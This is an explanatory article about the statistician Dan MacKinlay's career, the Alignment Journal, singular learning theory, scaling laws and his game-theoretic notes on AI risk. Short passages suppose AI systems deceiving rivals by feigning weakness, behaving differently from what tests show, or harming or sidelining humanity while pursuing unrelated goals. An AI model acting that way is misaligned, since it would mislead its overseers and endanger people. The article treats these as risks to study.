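# Dan MacKinlay's open notebook on singular learning theory and AI risk

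## Dan MacKinlay's career and how his open notebook works

Dan MacKinlay is an Australian statistician and machine learning researcher. He worked on statistical methods for scientific simulation at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, and has since moved to AI safety. He is one of two managing editors of the Alignment Journal, a peer-reviewed journal that opened to submissions in October 2026. He also keeps an open notebook on his personal website, where he publishes working notes, many of them unfinished, and continues to revise them. It has about a million words on subjects from Bayesian statistics to Indonesian food.

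Much of his recent writing concerns alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend. Developers train a system to score well on some measure, and it may learn to do so without doing what they wanted. Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that AI does harm on the scale of whole societies or humanity, up to human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Failed alignment can lead to catastrophe, but so can an owner using a perfectly obedient system as a weapon.

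### From ensemble filters to AI safety

MacKinlay was a musician before becoming a statistician. His CSIRO staff profile, *dan mackinlay*, mentions a "former life" remixing Indonesian music, and his website still has his reviews of the 2009 Jakarta Biennale and an honours thesis on the economics of Australian fisheries policy. He received a degree from the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in 2015. An online list of his publications, *Daniel MacKinlay*, gives 2021 as the date of his doctoral thesis, *Essays in simulation and stochastic processes*, and includes at least 22 papers from 2017 to 2025.

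At CSIRO he worked on what the profile calls model inversion, in which a scientist has a complicated physical simulation, sees some outputs in the real world, and wants to know which inputs produced them. The problem arises in water management, pollution analysis, minerals exploration and medical imaging.

*The Ensemble Kalman Update is an Empirical Matheron Update* (MacKinlay, 2025), a short paper that gives a good idea of his work in this period, showed that two methods with separate literatures perform the same calculation. The first, the ensemble Kalman filter, corrects large simulations as measurements arrive. A forecaster runs the simulation many times with slightly different states, uses the spread of the runs to represent the uncertainty, and then adjusts every run to account for the new measurement. In a simulation of a river catchment, for example, the measurement might be a gauge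 reading of five metres. If, across the runs, each extra metre at the gauge goes with half a unit more soil moisture, then a run that predicted three metres gets one more unit of soil moisture.

The second method, the Matheron update, is well established in geostatistics. It starts from a random draw of an unknown quantity $x$ together with an observable quantity $y$, where the two are jointly Gaussian, and corrects the draw once the real observation $y^*$ is known:

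$$x' = x + C_{xy}C_{yy}^{-1}(y^* - y)$$

Here $C_{xy}$ is the covariance between the unknown and the observable, and $C_{yy}$ is the covariance of the observable with itself. The corrected draw has exactly the conditional distribution of $x$ given the observation. MacKinlay proves this by computing the mean and covariance of the right-hand side, which determine a Gaussian distribution. He then replaces the exact means and covariances with estimates from the simulation runs and adds a small constant to make the matrix invertible, which gives the Kalman filter's formula.

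The filter is attractive because it can take much less computation than the ordinary Kalman update. For $N$ runs, $D_x$ unknowns and $D_y$ measured quantities, its work grows as $D_yN^2 + N^3 + D_xD_yN$, while the ordinary update needs on the order of $D_y^3$ operations. With a hundred runs and ten thousand quantities on each side, that is roughly ten billion operations instead of a trillion. MacKinlay calls the link between the methods simple, and thinks it is valuable because each field can borrow the other's techniques, such as the filter community's ways of stabilising noisy covariance estimates. The paper contains no experiments and does not address the harder question of when an ensemble converges to the true distribution. MacKinlay notes that practitioners rely on the filter for nonlinear measurements because it works.

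MacKinlay became interested in AI risk before he left CSIRO. *Dan Mackinlay*, a profile on the Future of Life Institute's website, still lists CSIRO as his employer. In it, he argues by analogy with evolutionary history that more cognitively powerful organisms can radically reshape the ecosystems they enter, and that people should take care to avoid the fate of the large animals that humans met as they spread. He does not give a probability for this outcome.

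MacKinlay changed careers around the turn of 2026. In December 2025, the notebook's front page, *Welcome to Dan's brain*, gave each page an index summary, a one-sentence description beginning "Wherein". According to the summary for "Hanging out my shingle", a Melbourne researcher has declined a post he had pursued for a decade and is offering to consult on AI safety from February 2026, with a mortgage limiting how long he can go without steady income. The summary doesn't name the post or the employer. Another entry records an unsuccessful application to the funder Open Philanthropy for a career-transition grant.

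By September 2026, his biography in the Alignment Journal described him as a former research scientist at Data61, CSIRO's information technology laboratory. It also listed LAIR2, the Melbourne AI Safety Hub, of which he is a founding member, and a research residency at the London Initiative for Safe AI. He holds the residency through PIBBSS, a fellowship run by the journal's parent organisation, Principles of Intelligence.

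### The Alignment Journal

MacKinlay and Jess Riedel, of NTT Research's Physics & Informatics Lab, lead the effort to start the Alignment Journal. In its first announcement, the journal's team argued that researchers do too little peer review because they gain little from it, and that the shortage is worse in alignment, where work is scattered across poorly suited venues. According to a longer post on the journal's planned features, traditional journals are slow and often unfamiliar with the alignment literature. Machine learning conferences are faster but favour short-term capability gains and draw on a restricted, rushed pool of reviewers. Online forums are faster still, but experts there mostly scrutinise the most popular posts and get no academic credit for it. The journal is for theory that needs more checking than a blog post gets but has no benchmark score to show a conference.

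Its main experiment is to pay reviewers. One possible schedule the organisers offered would pay $100 plus $20 a page, doubled for an excellent review. It would add $100 for each week the review arrives ahead of a four-week deadline and $300 for writing a public summary. A standard review of a 20-page paper, delivered in three weeks, would earn $600. An excellent one in two weeks, with the summary, would earn $1,500. The organisers considered it reasonable to spend about $3,000 a paper, given that a typical American research paper costs $50,000 to $200,000 to produce.

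They had already tried a simpler scheme on the proceedings of ODYSSEY, a 2025 alignment conference, at about $850 a paper. First reports came in promptly, but follow-up replies were slow. This is weak evidence that payment works, because reviewers also faced the conference deadline and nobody had been paid yet. The organisers acknowledge that editors might favour friends, that outsiders might see researchers as pocketing philanthropic funds, and that some government scientists and foreign students cannot accept payment. Those reviewers could direct the money to a charity, but the organisers admit this is a much weaker incentive.

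Under the plan, reviewers stay anonymous while they assess a paper, and the journal publishes their names by default if it accepts the paper. This rewards careful work with public credit. The organisers concede that it does less about careless rejection, since a reviewer who unjustly rejects a good paper stays anonymous.

Each accepted paper also has a "reviewer abstract", which the journal now calls a review summary. One of the reviewers writes it to help readers decide whether the paper is worth reading, so it covers weaknesses and likely audience as well as contents. Authors do not have to endorse it, but they can withdraw the paper if they cannot get it changed. The ODYSSEY examples suggest that reviewers will be willing to criticize papers. The abstract of one paper, on random behaviour in very wide neural networks, presents a promising candidate for an open conjecture. The paper's anonymous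 reviewer called the main result "a fairly straightforward extension of known results", but still found it useful.

The organisers want language models to help by suggesting reviewers, flagging checkable errors and comparing reviewers' comments with the paper's contents. Authors and reviewers may use AI freely but remain responsible for what they submit. If the journal supplies an AI-written report, it will probably withhold it until the human reviewers have posted theirs, so that the AI report does not anchor the discussion. Riedel told a reader worried about low-quality AI text that editors expect to reject poor submissions by hand at first, and that it is unclear how soon they will need automated tools.

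A senior editorial board, which had eight members at launch, makes the journal's scholarly decisions. It rules on scope, acceptance and appeals, and appoints and removes senior editors. The board works by consensus until the journal adopts a formal governance system. MacKinlay and Riedel control operations and strategy, and they can propose editorial policy but defer to the board on it. Seven advisers give general guidance but don't normally handle papers. Daniel Murfet, a mathematician at the research organisation Timaeus, is one of the senior editors, and is easy to confuse with MacKinlay because they have similar first names and interests.

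Readers of the Alignment Journal's first announcement on LessWrong, the online forum where much alignment research appears, questioned the organisers about its scope. One asked whether it would take speculative philosophy, arguing that the key questions in alignment are philosophical. The organisers called this a big question and asked for a list of exemplary papers. The scope published in September 2026 includes decision theory and moral philosophy, provided a conceptual argument is "precise enough to be wrong", which probably excludes the most exploratory philosophy. Another reader objected to the word "alignment", because some of the relevant theory concerns which systems would be safe even without human values. The objection has some force, since the journal kept the name but its published scope includes the general science of understanding, predicting and steering AI.

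A reader asked what would happen if AI companies offered funding, hoping to make capability evaluations more prestigious. The organisers replied that the risk of bias would outweigh the benefit of company money, though they would consider personal donations from company employees. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund provided the first year's money, with a supplement from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and support in kind from NTT Research, Riedel's employer. The acceptance rules also partly address the reader's concern, because editors decline evaluations that bring no theoretical or conceptual advance. Companies could still have influence through the people involved, since senior editor Benjamin Van Roy leads a team at Google DeepMind.

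MacKinlay's least settled answer was about replication. He wrote that the journal did not yet plan to support replications of empirical work because it wanted a tight theoretical scope at the start. He personally thought replication mattered less in machine learning than in the physical sciences, depending on what is meant by replication, but he also saw a strong argument for it and said he would follow the board. The September rules partly address the critics' concerns. Under these rules, the journal invites refutations of published results, and reviewers should trust an empirical claim less when others would struggle to reproduce it.

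The launch took longer than planned. The organisers had first said that submissions would open in April 2026 at the earliest. MacKinlay attributed most of the delay to recruiting a board that was respected, had time to volunteer and agreed on the journal's aims. He argued that the founders could not announce policies in the meantime because an editorial board must make its own decisions. The journal sent invitations to selected authors in September, and on 22 October 2026 MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced in *The Alignment Journal* that it was open to everyone. That day its home page advertised paid reviewing with a bonus for speed. It also listed a paper under review on how to delegate the approval of AI agents' actions when the agents themselves may be misaligned.

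### How the notebook works

On the notebook's front page, MacKinlay calls it a "higgledy heap of half-finished notebooks and occasional polished essays" and says he puts his thoughts online because they are no use if they stay in his head. On a page about Quarto, the publishing software he uses, he mentions that a blog of a million words takes a long time to build and load.

Each entry on the front page has a title, often a joking subtitle, then the index summary and subject tags. The main page on AI safety has the subtitle "Getting ready for the grown-ups to arrive". Its summary lists supply-chain data theft and autonomous weapons among the dangers, and its tags include "catastrophe" and "tail risk". Other tags are private jokes. "Faster pussycat" marks both a page on AI taking over human roles and a page on Zotero, a program for managing citations. Tags help readers find related notes,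 but they are a poor guide to how seriously MacKinlay takes a subject.

The index summaries need similar care because they are written in a mock-antique style and mostly list what a page covers, without always giving its conclusion. For example, the whole summary of "AI Zen Koans" is "Wherein a temple bell is heard as a decaying loss." Two pages share the title "Function approximation and interpolation" but have different summaries, as might be expected in notes that nobody has edited for publication.

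A proposal in the notebook is therefore not necessarily one MacKinlay endorses. For example, his page on improving peer review summarizes a scheme in which authors earn the right to submit by reviewing, and another that assigns reviewers at random. The Alignment Journal, which he now helps to run, plans to use neither. It pays its reviewers, and its editors pick them for expertise and interest. A research plan on the site may also be one that never went ahead, since several other pages have "Proposal" in the title, including the failed Open Philanthropy application.

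MacKinlay also rewrites pages without changing their titles, so someone who cites a note may be citing text that has since changed. The December 2025 front page is already out of date about his own work, since it shows him looking for consulting clients and not yet running a journal. The Matheron result appears both on a notebook page, which he can alter at any time, and in a paper in the proceedings of a 2025 conference, so the paper is safer to cite. When a note has no published counterpart, the citation needs the date on which the reader saw it.

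## Singular learning theory and why large neural networks generalise

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training changes them to reduce the loss, a measure of the network's error on its training data. A network with more parameters than data points can usually fit that data in a huge number of ways, most of which predict new data badly, but trained networks tend to predict well. MacKinlay covers this puzzle, which his index calls the "paradox of surplus weights", on a page titled "Overparameterization in large models". The page also covers double descent, in which error on new data falls, rises and then falls again as networks get larger. The index summary refers to training error instead, which must be a slip.

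*My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (Skalse, 2023) illustrates the puzzle with a polynomial of degree 500,000 fitted to 50,000 points. About 450,000 degrees of freedom are left over, so the curve could do almost anything between the points. Neural networks have similar freedom. The lecture *Inductive bias and feature-learning, two challenges understanding DNNs* (Louis, 2025) describes experiments in which networks reached zero error on randomised data, which they could do only by memorising the individual answers. The same kind of network could have memorised the real data too, so something must steer it towards solutions that generalise.

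The puzzle is less acute for the largest models. *Current Neural Networks Are Not Overparametrized* (2025) argues that essentially no network in practical use has more parameters than data points. Another of MacKinlay's pages estimates that models can memorise 2 to 3.6 bits per parameter. If so, a network with fewer parameters than data points can store less than four bits per data point, which limits how much it can memorise. But even for these models, parameter count is a poor measure of complexity, because many different parameter settings can produce the same behaviour. Singular learning theory (SLT), developed by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, replaces it with a better measure.

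### Why counting parameters fails

A Bayesian statistician can judge a model by the probability it gives to the observed data, averaged over all its parameter settings. The negative logarithm of that probability is the free energy, and a lower value is better. The classical approximation, the Bayesian information criterion, is

$$F_n \approx nL_n(w^*) + \frac{d}{2}\log n$$

where $n$ is the number of data points, $w^*$ is the best parameter setting, $L_n(w^*)$ is the average loss there, and $d$ is the number of parameters. Each extra parameter costs half of $\log n$. This follows from assuming that the loss is shaped like a bowl around $w^*$. In a bowl with more dimensions, settings with nearly the lowest loss take up a smaller share of the space.

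The approximation works for regular models, in which every parameter setting gives a different probability distribution and any small change of parameters has a measurable effect on that distribution. Neural networks break these conditions, which makes them singular. Many use ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Doubling the weights going into such a unit and halving those coming out leaves the network's behaviour unchanged. The bowl is therefore flat in some directions, and the classical calculation fails because it requires the loss to curve upward in every direction. Hodgkinson, van der Heide and colleagues (2023) also point out that classical criteria assume a large-data limit, so they do not suit models with more parameters than data points.

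Watanabe's formula also holds for singular models:

$$F_n \approx nL_n(w^*) + \lambda\log n - (m-1)\log\log n$$

Here $\lambda$ is the learning coefficient, which acts as an effective number of parameters divided by two. The multiplicity $m$ is a positive integer that, roughly speaking, exceeds one when several equally flat sets of solutions cross. Both numbers describe how the volume of good parameter settings shrinks as the standard gets stricter. If $V(\epsilon)$ is the volume of settings whose loss is within $\epsilon$ of the minimum, then for small $\epsilon$

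$$V(\epsilon) \approx c\,\epsilon^{\lambda}(-\log\epsilon)^{m-1}$$

for some constant $c$. With $n$ data points, the data can distinguish differences in average loss of about $1/n$. Setting $\epsilon = 1/n$ and taking the negative logarithm gives the two penalty terms in the free energy, plus a constant.

Suppose a model has two parameters and its loss is $w_1^2 + w_2^2$, an ordinary bowl, so that $\lambda = 1$ and $m = 1$. With $n = 10{,}000$, the penalty is $\log 10{,}000$, or about 9.2. If the loss is instead $w_1^2w_2^2$, it is zero whenever either parameter is zero, so the best settings form two lines that cross at the origin. Then $\lambda = 1/2$ and $m = 2$, and the penalty is $4.6 - 2.2$, or about 2.4. The classical formula gives 9.2 for both models because both have two parameters.

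If both parameters lie between −1 and 1, the settings whose loss is within 1/10,000 of the minimum fill about 0.008% of the square for the bowl and about 5.6% for the crossed lines, some 700 times as much.

*DSLT 2. Why Neural Networks obey Occam’s Razor*, a tutorial on the theory, explains how the formula trades accuracy against complexity. Suppose one solution has $\lambda = 10$ and another has $\lambda = 50$ but an average loss 0.01 lower. With 10,000 data points, the second solution's total loss is 100 lower but its complexity penalty is about 370 higher, so the formula favours the first. With 100,000 points, the second solution's total loss is 1,000 lower and its penalty only about 460 higher, so the formula favours it instead. SLT researchers call the switch between these two sample sizes a phase transition. For a Bayesian learner with enough data, the expected excess error on new data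 is about $\lambda/n$, so a network with millions of parameters can generalise well if its $\lambda$ is small.

### Measuring the local learning coefficient

Nobody can calculate $\lambda$ exactly for a realistic network. Researchers instead estimate a local learning coefficient (LLC), which measures the effective complexity of a trained network near one parameter setting. MacKinlay's page "Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient" covers a method that samples other settings around the trained one. The more steeply the loss rises as the parameters move away, the higher the network's effective complexity.

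The sampler starts at the trained parameters $w^*$ and takes many small steps, each with three parts:

$$\Delta w = \frac{\epsilon}{2}\left[-n\beta\nabla L_B(w) + \gamma(w^*-w)\right] + \text{noise}$$

In this equation, $\epsilon$ is the step size. The gradient term, calculated on a small random batch $B$ of the data, pushes the sampler towards lower loss. The term with $\gamma$ pulls it back towards $w^*$ so that it does not drift to a different solution. The random noise, with variance $\epsilon$, makes it explore instead of settling at the bottom. The inverse temperature $\beta$ controls how strongly the loss constrains the sampler, and the method sets it to $1/\log n$. At this value, the sampler's average loss approximates the free energy well.

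The estimate is then

$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\left[\text{average sampled loss} - L_n(w^*)\right]$$

For example, with 10,000 data points, $n\beta$ is about 1,086. If the sampled settings have an average loss 0.05 higher than the trained network's, the estimated LLC is about 54. A regular network with that LLC would have about 108 parameters.

The main test of this method is in *The Local Learning Coefficient* by Lau, Furman, Murfet and colleagues (2023), which appeared at a statistics conference in 2025. The researchers began with deep linear networks, which multiply their input by a series of matrices. A single matrix could compute the same function, but the parameters of these networks have the same kind of redundancy as those of more useful networks, and mathematicians have worked out their exact learning coefficients. The estimates closely matched the theoretical values in networks of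 up to 100 million parameters. They remained accurate when the researchers started the sampler from a solution found by ordinary training, as they would have to in practice.

The team then trained ResNet18, a standard image classifier, on small photographs, varying one training setting at a time. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and higher momentum all gave a lower LLC and better accuracy on new images. The training loss fell to zero in most runs, so it could not have revealed these differences. This is good evidence that the LLC measures a real property of a network that the loss misses, but weaker evidence that the estimated values are accurate, because nobody knows the true LLC of ResNet18. The researchers recommend comparing estimates between similar models instead of relying on the absolute values.

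MacKinlay's repository *lambda_hat* addresses this gap between linear and realistic networks by testing LLC estimators on nonlinear networks with up to about 100,000 parameters. At that size, he can compare their estimates with those from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slower but well-established sampler whose results he treats as the true values. He expects this check to become impractical for larger networks or datasets, so it can show which estimators are accurate on small nonlinear networks but not whether they stay accurate at the scale of a language model.

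The choice of sampler matters. *From Global to Local* (2025) compared common samplers on deep linear networks and favoured one that adjusts its step size for each parameter according to recent gradients. MacKinlay's page also covers this kind of adjustment. The paper acknowledges that no theory yet explains why such samplers work in landscapes with so many flat directions.

### A mixed test of the theory

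In *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking*, Lakkapragada (2025) tested whether free energy could predict when sudden changes happen in training. In grokking, a network first memorises its training examples and only much later starts to answer unseen ones correctly. Lakkapragada borrowed a law from chemistry and proposed that the time this takes depends exponentially on the change in free energy.

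Lakkapragada trained 500 small networks to add numbers modulo 53, showing each one 40% of the possible sums. Only 168 grokked. Among these, the change in free energy was consistently but weakly related to the delay. The paper is inconsistent about the sign of the change, which makes it hard to tell whether the relationship runs in the predicted direction. A second experiment used 60 even smaller networks that go through several visible transitions. It was inconclusive because the direction of the trend depended on how he identified the transitions.

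These results are only weak evidence against SLT itself. In chemistry, the speed of a reaction depends on the height of the energy barrier between the starting and final states, but Lakkapragada measured only the difference between those states. He lists measuring the barrier as future work.

His tests of the LLC were more informative. For networks that multiply two low-rank matrices, theory predicts an LLC of $100r - 0.5r^2$ when the input has 100 dimensions and the rank is $r$. The fitted curve was $87.3r - 0.43r^2$ plus a constant, which has the right shape but coefficients about 13% to 14% too small. Polynomials are regular models, so their LLC should be about half their degree, but the estimates were lower. Lakkapragada suggests that different polynomials become identical when the inputs are confined to a short interval, but two different polynomials never agree on a whole interval.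 A more likely explanation is that very high powers of a number below one are tiny, so changing their coefficients barely affects the loss. Some of the polynomials also had more coefficients than the 500 data points could determine. If these effects explain the low estimates, the estimator was measuring how many parameters mattered in practice, which differs from the theoretical value but may be more useful.

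Comparisons between different kinds of network need care, according to a footnote in the paper. On a task with wave-shaped data, a wide network meant to represent memorisation had a lower LLC than a compact model designed to generalise. A lower LLC therefore does not always mean better predictions, although it did accompany them in the ResNet18 experiments.

### Looking for changes inside a network

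The main hope for SLT in alignment is that it could reveal when a network's internal structure changes during training. Researchers call this approach developmental interpretability, and MacKinlay's page on it covers abrupt transitions and critical learning periods. In *You're Measuring Model Complexity Wrong*, Hoogland and van Wingerden (2023) present LLC estimation as the foundation of the approach and suggest that it could also help detect when a model produces its answers in an unusual way.

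In a talk called *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, Hoogland (2025) connects this to how developers align models. He argues that every alignment technique in practical use is an existing training method with different data. For instance, developers train a model on examples of helpful behaviour much as they trained it on internet text. If he is right, developers need to know how data shapes a model's internal structure, because two models could pass the same behavioural tests for different reasons and then act differently in a new situation.

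Some evidence suggests that the LLC can help. Lau and colleagues cite earlier work in which changes in the estimated LLC marked stages in a small language model's development of in-context learning, the ability to pick up a pattern from examples in its input. But because the LLC is a single number for a whole network, it can show that something has changed without showing what. In a large model, many overlapping changes could be hard to tell apart. Anyone using the LLC as an alarm would still need other interpretability methods to establish whether a change was dangerous.

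MacKinlay thought LLC estimation promising enough to include in his unsuccessful application to Open Philanthropy. According to its index summary, the application proposed estimating the LLC with Murfet using Markov chain Monte Carlo, the family of random-walk methods that includes the sampler above. It also proposed a programme on "Bias-Robust Oversight" at the University of Technology Sydney's Human Technology Institute. MacKinlay tags his pages on SLT and the LLC "AI safety". He doesn't say in the tags or summaries how much he thinks SLT could reduce the risk from AI, and better estimation would only be a step towards that.

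### Does SLT explain generalisation?

Some critics think SLT adds little to older explanations based on simplicity bias. On Louis's account, a network with random parameters is much more likely to compute a simple function than a complicated one, because simple functions correspond to more parameter settings. Training then tends to find a simple function that fits the data. A Bayesian average over all parameter settings already accounts for this bias, so critics ask why anyone needs algebraic geometry as well.

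The best reply is that SLT is more useful in practice. Nobody can compute that average for a large network, but SLT reduces its main features to $\lambda$ and $m$, and researchers can estimate $\lambda$ around a single trained network. This lets them follow one network through training, which they can't do with a general argument about random functions.

SLT only partly explains generalisation, though. A network's design determines which functions have many equivalent parameter settings, and the theory does not guarantee that these functions describe the real world. Defenders can reply that Watanabe's formula concerns accuracy on the true source of the data, so a solution that merely memorises will eventually lose to one that generalises. But the formula holds as the amount of data grows while the network stays the same size. It offers less reassurance about networks with more parameters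 than data, the case that made generalisation puzzling in the first place.

Another objection is that developers train networks with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) or a variant of it, not by Bayesian sampling. SGD repeatedly adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss on small batches of data. A large region of good solutions doesn't help if training never reaches it. *Almost Bayesian* (Hennick and De Baerdemacker, 2026) models the late stages of SGD as diffusion through a porous material, in which some places are harder to reach than others. It shows that, with reasonable training settings, SGD settles locally into a version of the Bayesian distribution modified to account for how accessible each region is.

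This partly closes the gap between theory and practice. The result applies to plain SGD and assumes that a steady state exists, which the paper does not guarantee. It also describes behaviour near a solution, not how training reached that solution instead of a distant one. The objection matters less for the LLC as a measurement, since the shape of the loss around a trained network does not depend on how the developer arrived at that network.

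### Scaling laws

MacKinlay also has notes on scaling laws, which are fitted relations between a model's performance and its size, data or computing power. These help developers decide how to spend a budget even if nobody can explain why the relation holds. Researchers usually find them by training a series of models of increasing size, which is expensive. His page "Scaling laws for very large neural nets" covers an observational alternative that uses nearly a hundred public models. Their scores on different tests tend to rise together, so a researcher can summarise each model with a few underlying capability scores and study how these relate to computing power. This is much cheaper, but public models differ in many ways besides size, so the pattern is a less reliable guide to what would happen if a developer only made one of them bigger.

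According to its index summary, the page also reports that reinforcement learning scales far worse than inference-time compute. In reinforcement learning, a developer trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at a task. Inference-time compute is the computing power a finished model uses to answer a question, for example by reasoning for longer. On this account, multiplying the computing power used for reinforcement learning improves performance much less than multiplying the computing power used for each answer.

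The summary dates from December 2025 at the latest, and the claim may not hold for newer training methods. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems*, a post from August 2026, argues that scaling definitely works, but only with very careful engineering, because there are many ways to get it wrong. Disappointing returns from reinforcement learning in 2025 could therefore reflect immature methods rather than a lasting limit. However, the post's argument is about scaling in general and does not establish that reinforcement learning has caught up.

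Even if the claim still holds, developers should not necessarily spend less on reinforcement learning. They pay for training once but pay for inference every time someone uses the model. If $10 million of extra training gave the same improvement as an extra cent of computing per question, training would be cheaper after a billion questions. MacKinlay's page "Operationalising the bitter lessons in compute and cleverness" deals with this kind of substitution. The two methods also work together, since developers use reinforcement learning to teach models to reason at length.

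## His notes on AI risk, cooperation and manipulation

In his Future of Life Institute profile, MacKinlay compares AI's arrival to that of humans among the megafauna, very large animals such as giant kangaroos and ground sloths. Many of these species died out after humans reached their continents. He expects AI to be the most disruptive arrival yet because the world is more interconnected than ever before.

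The analogy works best as an argument that harm does not require hostility. Human hunters had nothing against giant kangaroos, and an AI could likewise do enormous damage while pursuing an unrelated goal. The analogy is weaker as a forecast, partly because researchers still dispute how many of the extinctions were due to humans and how many to changes in climate. The animals also had no influence over what humans were like, whereas people build and test AI systems and can decline to use them.

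MacKinlay hopes that powerful models might "co-evolve" with people. This fits a common explanation for why Africa kept more of its large animals than Australia or the Americas did, which is that African animals evolved alongside humans and had time to adapt. But those animals had hundreds of thousands of years, and new AI models appear every few months.

Some of his other notes suggest a less catastrophic outlook. According to *Welcome to Dan's brain*, one page presents the Industrial Revolution as a past singularity, and markets and bureaucracies as information-processing systems with growing reach. On that view, people have already lived through the arrival of something more powerful than any individual. This is only partly reassuring, because markets and bureaucracies have always needed human workers. On his superintelligence page, MacKinlay raises the harder question of whether machines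 that did not need people would pension them off.

In a LessWrong comment, MacKinlay also recommends George Hosu's essay "The world won't end, but we should be ashamed for trying". He says that Hosu relies less on evolutionary analogies and asks why people so often bring an apocalypse closer while trying to avoid it. Hosu mainly compares nuclear weapons, which countries raced to build, with biological weapons, which they mostly did not. If rivals can refrain from building one dangerous technology, a race to build another is not inevitable. However, the Soviet Union kept a large secret biological weapons programme after signing the 1972 ban, and AI is far more profitable than biological weapons. MacKinlay does not say whether he shares the confidence expressed in the essay's title.

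Another counterargument is that AI will change the world too slowly to overwhelm it. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* rejects "fast takeoff", in which AI capabilities quickly outgrow human control. The essay is more useful as an alternative worldview than as a refutation, because it does not try to rebut opposing arguments point by point. The speed of change matters a great deal to MacKinlay's view because his main hope is that people and AI systems will deal with each other repeatedly.

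### Repeated games and opponent shaping

MacKinlay expresses that hope in terms of game theory. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. In his profile, he says that people and AI can find "arbitrarily good" equilibria as long as they play repeated games, but that a dominant agent in a one-off game has no reason to cooperate. He considers such models under-explored and likes that they don't depend on how an AI works internally. He sees them as a complement to singular learning theory.

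The prisoner's dilemma shows why repetition matters. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. In a single round, each player scores more by defecting, whatever the other does.

Now suppose the players meet indefinitely and value each round at $\delta$ times the one before. Each starts by cooperating, and responds to any defection by defecting forever. Continued cooperation is worth $3/(1-\delta)$ to each player. Defecting brings 5 points at once and 1 in every later round, so cooperation is at least as good when

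$$\frac{3}{1-\delta} \ge 5 + \frac{\delta}{1-\delta}, \quad\text{which means}\quad \delta \ge \frac{1}{2}$$

At $\delta = 0.9$, cooperation is worth 30 points and defection 14. At $\delta = 0.3$, cooperation is worth about 4.3 and defection 5.4, so the threat of retaliation is too weak to deter defection.

Players may not reach a good equilibrium even if one exists, since defecting forever is also an equilibrium. MacKinlay discusses this problem in a LessWrong review, *Opponent shaping as a model for manipulation and cooperation*. He says he is not a specialist in reinforcement learning and asks readers to find his errors. He reports that two standard learning agents playing the repeated game almost always end up defecting.

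The two agents, Alice and Bob, each have a strategy with adjustable parameters and a value $V$, the agent's expected long-term reward. An ordinary learner, which MacKinlay calls naive, changes its parameters to raise its own value, treating the other player as a fixed part of the environment. If Alice's behaviour were fixed, Bob would always gain by defecting. Alice learns in the same way, so both drift towards defection.

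Opponent shaping is learning that takes into account how one's own actions change what another agent learns. The first such method, Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), dates from 2018. Bob imagines Alice taking one ordinary learning step of size $\eta$, and adjusts his strategy to do well after she has taken it. His update becomes

$$\nabla_B V_B + \eta\,(\nabla_B\nabla_A V_A)\,\nabla_A V_B$$

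The first term is the naive update. In the second, the matrix $\nabla_B\nabla_A V_A$ measures how a change in Bob's strategy would alter Alice's next step, and $\nabla_A V_B$ measures how a change in Alice's strategy would affect Bob. MacKinlay's formula swaps $V_A$ and $V_B$ in this term. This must be a slip, because the swapped version treats Alice's step as fixed and so omits the influence on her learning that he describes.

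Two LOLA agents learn to cooperate in the repeated dilemma, but the method is impractical. If each agent has a million parameters, the matrix has a trillion entries, and estimates of it from sampled games are very noisy. Bob also needs to see all of Alice's parameters.

Advantage Alignment, which Duque and colleagues introduced in 2024, avoids the matrix. An action's advantage is how much better it is than the agent's average action in the same situation. Bob replaces his own advantage at time $t$ with

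$$A^*_t = A^B_t + \beta\gamma\left(\sum_{k<t}\gamma^{t-k}A^B_k\right)A^A_t$$

Here $\gamma$ discounts rewards by time, and $\beta$ sets how much weight Bob gives to shaping Alice. If the history of the game has been good for Bob, the sum is positive and he becomes more likely to repeat actions that are good for Alice. He becomes less likely to repeat them if the history has been bad for him.

For example, let $\beta = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, and suppose that cooperating now has an advantage of −1 for Bob and 3 for Alice. If the only previous round had an advantage of 2 for Bob, the extra term is $0.9 \times 1.8 \times 3$, or about 4.9. Bob's total is then about 3.9, so he learns to cooperate. If the previous round had an advantage of −2, his total is about −5.9, so he learns not to cooperate. The result is close to tit-for-tat, in which a player copies the other's last move.

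Duque and colleagues found this pattern across ten training runs. They also held a tournament in the Coin Game, where a player can gain by taking coins at the other's expense. In MacKinlay's reading, every kind of opponent benefited from facing an Advantage Alignment agent except one that always cooperated, and so never retaliated.

MacKinlay misreads another of their experiments, in which seven agents shared apple bushes that could die from overharvesting. He writes that two opponent-shaping agents encouraged the other five to preserve the bushes, but the caption he reproduces describes five shapers playing against two exploiters. The shapers kept more bushes alive for longer than ordinary learners did in the same position. This shows that a cooperative majority can limit the damage from a selfish minority, which is less impressive than two agents getting five others to cooperate.

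More than one algorithm can produce cooperation. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* achieved it with a different method, in a harder game where cooperating takes a series of actions instead of a single choice. Researchers have also trained language-model agents to shape one another, both to exploit and to cooperate.

Advantage Alignment still requires Bob to observe the whole game and Alice's actual rewards, and to estimate her advantages well enough to predict how she will learn. It also assumes that she uses a softmax policy, which chooses better actions more often without always choosing the best. MacKinlay adds that learning to cooperate might take a few million interactions, too many for most real disputes.

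### When one side cannot retaliate

MacKinlay is most optimistic about agents of similar ability. In the original LOLA experiments, an agent that modelled its opponent as another LOLA agent gained no significant advantage over ordinary LOLA. He concludes that the arms race of mutual modelling is short and that powerful AIs may settle into "Mutually Assured Shaping", since an agent would lose more than it gained by trying to dominate an equal. The experiments don't establish this, because they tested one extra level of modelling in simple games and didn't measure what an agent loses when it tries to dominate another and fails.

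He sees a danger when agents misjudge each other. An AI that wrongly thinks its rival is weak may try to exploit it and start a destructive conflict. A strong agent might pretend to be weak to lure a rival into that mistake. Stability would then depend on whether agents can credibly show their strength.

If the difference in power is large and real, repetition may not help. In the example above, retaliation reduces the defector's reward to 1 point a round. Suppose instead that a powerful AI could still get $p$ points a round after people stopped cooperating with it. Cooperation then requires

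$$\delta \ge \frac{2}{5-p}$$

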